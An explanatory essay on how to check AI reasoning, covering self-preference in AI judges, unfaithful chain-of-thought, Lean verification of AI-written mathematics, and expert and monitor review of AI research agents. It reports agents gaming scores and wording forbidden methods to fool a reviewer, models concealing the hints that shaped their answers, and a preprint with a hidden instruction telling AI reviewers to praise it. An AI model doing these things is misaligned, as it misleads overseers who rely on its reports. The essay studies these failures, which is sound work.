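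A model can be right to favour its own answers, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated cases where the model's preferred answer was its own and better from cases where it was its own and worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified, and models that were better at a task were also better at judging it. But models still showed harmful self-preference when they had answered badly. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they did err, this bias was more pronounced than in weaker models. Reasoning at length before grading reduced it.

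An average score can hide a model's failure to find its own errors. Suppose a model compares its answers with another model's on questions where exactly one of the two is right, and its own is right 80% of the time. If it always picks its own answer, it will be right 80% of the time and look like a decent judge. But it will miss every one of its own errors, the only cases where the check was needed.

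A model from another developer isn't grading its own answers, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found this overlap when the researchers measured it in two other ways. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so self-preference extends to similar models. For the reason the 7.6% figure illustrated, a weaker checker that makes different mistakes from the model it checks can be more useful than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes.

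The resident therefore has some reason to get her second opinion from a different company's model. But she can't easily tell how different the two models are, because the companies may have trained them on much the same text, and one may have trained its model on the other's output.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

Someone checking an AI's verdict might ask how it reached the verdict and look for the mistake in its explanation. That works only if the explanation describes what really produced the verdict. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader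 would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that led to it.

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Unlike a person who rationalises, the model had no pride to protect, but its explanation was still wrong, probably because it had learned to explain sums from textbooks and to do them in some other way.

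A model's fluent apology for a mistake is poor evidence that it has good judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify the answer that a teenager had written. The experimenters then told each model which answer was the teenager's and asked it to explain its reasoning. Models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations and usually began by thanking the user, yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The experiment didn't test whether models would do better on another try in the same conversation after criticising themselves.

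Models may nevertheless have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and position. It very rarely reported an inserted thought when there was none.

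If that result carried over to errors in reasoning, which nobody has shown, a model's report of an error would deserve attention, because false alarms would be rare. But if the model reported no error, that would be very little reassurance, because it would miss four out of five problems. The resident can still examine the AI's explanation as an argument about her letter, since whether accidents vary by chance from year to year doesn't depend on how the AI came to mention it.

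## Outside checks on AI reasoning

A model that checks its own work can miss the same fault every time, so anyone who relies on it needs a check with different weaknesses. The most independent check in wide use is proof software. Lean, the formal language Epoch AI used for its mathematics problems, and HOL Light both rely on a proof-checking kernel. These kernels are not trained on human writing, so they are very unlikely to share a language model's misunderstandings.

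OpenAI now uses Lean on a large scale. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model that had tried roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). The company warned that some of the others could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which spoiled an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

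### What Lean confirms

Lean rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign, but programmers can mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and carry on. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a project can therefore run without errors even though its main theorem is unproved. Software can list all of these gaps and every axiom a theorem depends on. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), language models wrote a long computer science proof in Lean, and an automatic audit found no gaps and only the three standard axioms of classical mathematics. A researcher who helped prove the original theorem also helped check the Lean statement and all the definitions behind it, because the kernel can't check whether they match the meaning in the original paper.

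A correct proof can fail to prove the intended theorem if a definition it uses is wrong. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a project defined "prime", in another file, as "odd number". Lean would accept a very easy proof, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. A reader who didn't open the other file could think the project had proved Goldbach's conjecture.

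*MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real but less drastic case from OpenAI's release. The manuscript claims that a certain two-dimensional geometric object exists, but the Lean statement doesn't require the object to be two-dimensional. OpenAI's notes disclose the omission. Even so, when the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, access to every file and had it compare the two versions, it focused on details of the proof and reported that the versions matched. The relevant definitions made up 24 of the project's 4,550 items, about 0.5%, and a program that traces what a statement depends on can pick them out. The researchers' review of 201 of OpenAI's main results is preliminary, and they haven't yet tested whether such a program helps reviewers find more discrepancies.

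People also make mistakes when translating theorems into Lean. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal by hand, without the proofs. They reviewed every translation and then had Claude and GPT models audit them. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. One theorem bounds a positive probability from above by a multiple of log ℓ, so it fails when ℓ is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

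The audit instructions also invited the models to look for a much simpler proof, or a disproof, since either would suggest that the Lean statement was wrong. This check would immediately catch the false version of Goldbach's conjecture. The specialists missed eleven errors and Astra overlooked a missing dimension, so it seems wise to have both people and models read the statement.

The Lean statement of one of OpenAI's most important claims is easier to trust than some others. The claim concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, and that somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check. But they also report that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean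 statements in the release matched the original problems.

### A correct theorem with a faulty proof

Even if the statement is right, a Lean proof may not support the argument written in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed this with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but the correct value is 1. Astra found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a different proof, which Lean accepted. A student who had submitted the wrong proof and checked only whether Lean accepted the code would think her own proof was right.

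The researchers found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean version of OpenAI's most famous result. In September the company had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the Lean version needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both an estimate and the argument for it. Astra located the extra derivative in under four minutes, but the researchers had told it which lemma worried them.

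Bastounis and his colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If there are two proofs, the one mathematicians will read hasn't been checked by machine. Mathematicians reuse lemmas and methods as well as theorems, and anyone who borrows the four-derivative lemma will be relying on something that the matching Lean code doesn't establish.

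The same paper argues that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose, because the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. That result applies to procedures meant to work on every possible text, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as the researchers did.

### Experts who know the question

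Most reasoning has no formal version, so somebody who understands the subject has to judge it. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found judges who had already spent months on the same questions. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each question, six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what the agent wrote.

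They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the paper on unusual data, the agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". A program that re-ran the experiments could confirm every number without detecting that the conclusion didn't follow.

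Each agent could send its finished paper to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. However, the reviewer listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. The AIs therefore seem to have been better here at finding errors than at correcting their own. Kirgis and his colleagues are cautious about the reviewer's success, though, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

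The human graders weren't fully independent either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The sample was also tiny, though a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in much the same ways. Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper would avoid some of the graders' bias, but they are unreliable in other ways. In two separate years, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected.

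An expert review also stops being a separate check if the expert hands the paper to a chatbot. Retraction Watch describes a preprint with a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to give the paper a good review. The instruction was in one of the figures, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. Checking can also continue after publication. *Science* has issued an expression of concern about the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The three had found inconsistencies in their data, but they say a new analysis supports the original findings.

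### Who chooses the experts

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and arranged for outside experts to examine two of them. One of the two was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. The experts included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they stated in an open letter that taking part did not mean certifying the result. OpenAI published both the written proof and the Lean version, so other people can check the result too.

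OpenAI did not publish the other proof, which is 1,147 pages long and concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Five physicists have it and, according to Hindustan Times, want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, everyone else has to rely on a group that OpenAI brought in.

AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians, had warned against this practice the day before. OpenAI had consulted the panel about the earlier release, but AGMAI is independent and did not endorse those findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The panel advised companies not to choose which mathematicians see results first, because this gives unequal access, lets a company borrow the experts' reputation and biases the selection. It preferred public repositories outside the company's control, formal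 proofs, and information about how the company had selected its problems.

Knowing how results were selected helps because even a good filter lets some errors through when there are many failed attempts. Suppose that whenever OpenAI's model failed on one of the 4,000 problems, it produced a wrong but plausible proof, and that the company's checks passed 2% of these proofs. Then about 74 of the 372 published results would be wrong. Lean would reject almost all such proofs if the formal statements were right, so this concern applies mainly to the results without Lean proofs.

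### Scores on tests that people set

Another way to check research is to measure whether its product works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including sycophancy, deception and the invention of claims that a source doesn't support. The researchers chose the faults and the tests. They told the agents the names of the tests that counted towards their scores but didn't show them the questions, and for each fault they kept one further test secret.

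The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% therefore scored 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that scored 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third would get 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.53. The researchers also disqualified any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

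For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret test. This result is better evidence than the agents' ordinary scores, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If the scores of 150 equally good methods differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, an advantage that a fresh test removes. The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results.

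People can use such a test without following the agent's reasoning. But the tests cover only the faults that people thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may have no test. Some of the tests used a language model to grade answers, so their independence also depends on that model.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the agents that failed in Kirgis's experiment. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Chen's agents didn't have to decide what counted as a good answer, because people had already defined a score for it.

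### The same model as researcher and monitor

Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the agents in Chen's experiment. Before training began, one copy read an agent's code and rejected it if it used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another copy compared the code with the agent's written description. After each run, a monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed every case the monitor flagged.

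These checks confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents planned how to describe a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating attempts became a winning method.

The true rate could be higher, since 2.4% includes only what Opus 4.8 classified as cheating. If the model classifies a dubious practice as acceptable, one copy may use it and another may approve it. The researchers were right not to rely on the monitor to protect the secret tests. They used the operating system to block the agents' access to those files, which works regardless of Opus 4.8's judgment. They also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might do worse against agents that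 were.

In a further experiment, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Its best attempt, from about 60 hours of work, scored 65% on an automated audit that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A fault that the audit doesn't provoke would not affect either score.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how automated alignment research could go wrong without any sabotage. AI agents' research, and their assessment of a new system's safety, might look convincing but contain a serious error. If people find the work hard to judge and other agents tend to make the same error, nobody will notice it, and the developers will be confident in a system that is not safe.

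### What checking costs

A check is useful only if it costs less than doing the work again, and checks that are more independent often cost more. In Chen's experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's mathematical results cost $100 to $1,000 to produce. An expert who took 40 hours to check one manuscript at $150 an hour would cost $6,000. Checking all 722 manuscripts would take nearly 29,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work.

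Some manuscripts may take even longer to check because they are hard to read. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports mathematician Melissa Lee's account of a colleague who tried to read one on a problem that had long interested him. He said he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it for review. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the famous claims, and it called the claim a serious hallucination. That check took little effort, but it doesn't settle whether the proof is wrong or the model rejected the claim only because it seemed implausible.

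Lean is unusual because it is independent and takes little effort to run. Models can now do much of the translation into Lean. OpenAI had a Lean version of its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis a day after the original, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. People then need to read only the statement and its definitions to know what the software has proved, but to trust the written proof, they also have to compare it with the Lean version. Few other subjects have a similar check. The resident's accident figures come close, since looking them up is much less work than carrying out her own study.

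In other cases, the cost has to be weighed against what an error would do. If *p* is the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, *d* the share of such errors that a check catches, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through, the check is worth its cost *c* when

*pdL* > *c*

Suppose the chance of an error, *p*, is 5%. Suppose also that a second look by a similar model costs $4 and catches 10% of errors, while an expert costs $6,000 and catches 80%. If an error would cost $1 million, the model's check is worth $5,000 and the expert's is worth $40,000, so both are worth paying for. If an error would cost $50,000, the model's check is worth $250 and the expert's is worth $2,000, so only the model's is worth paying for.
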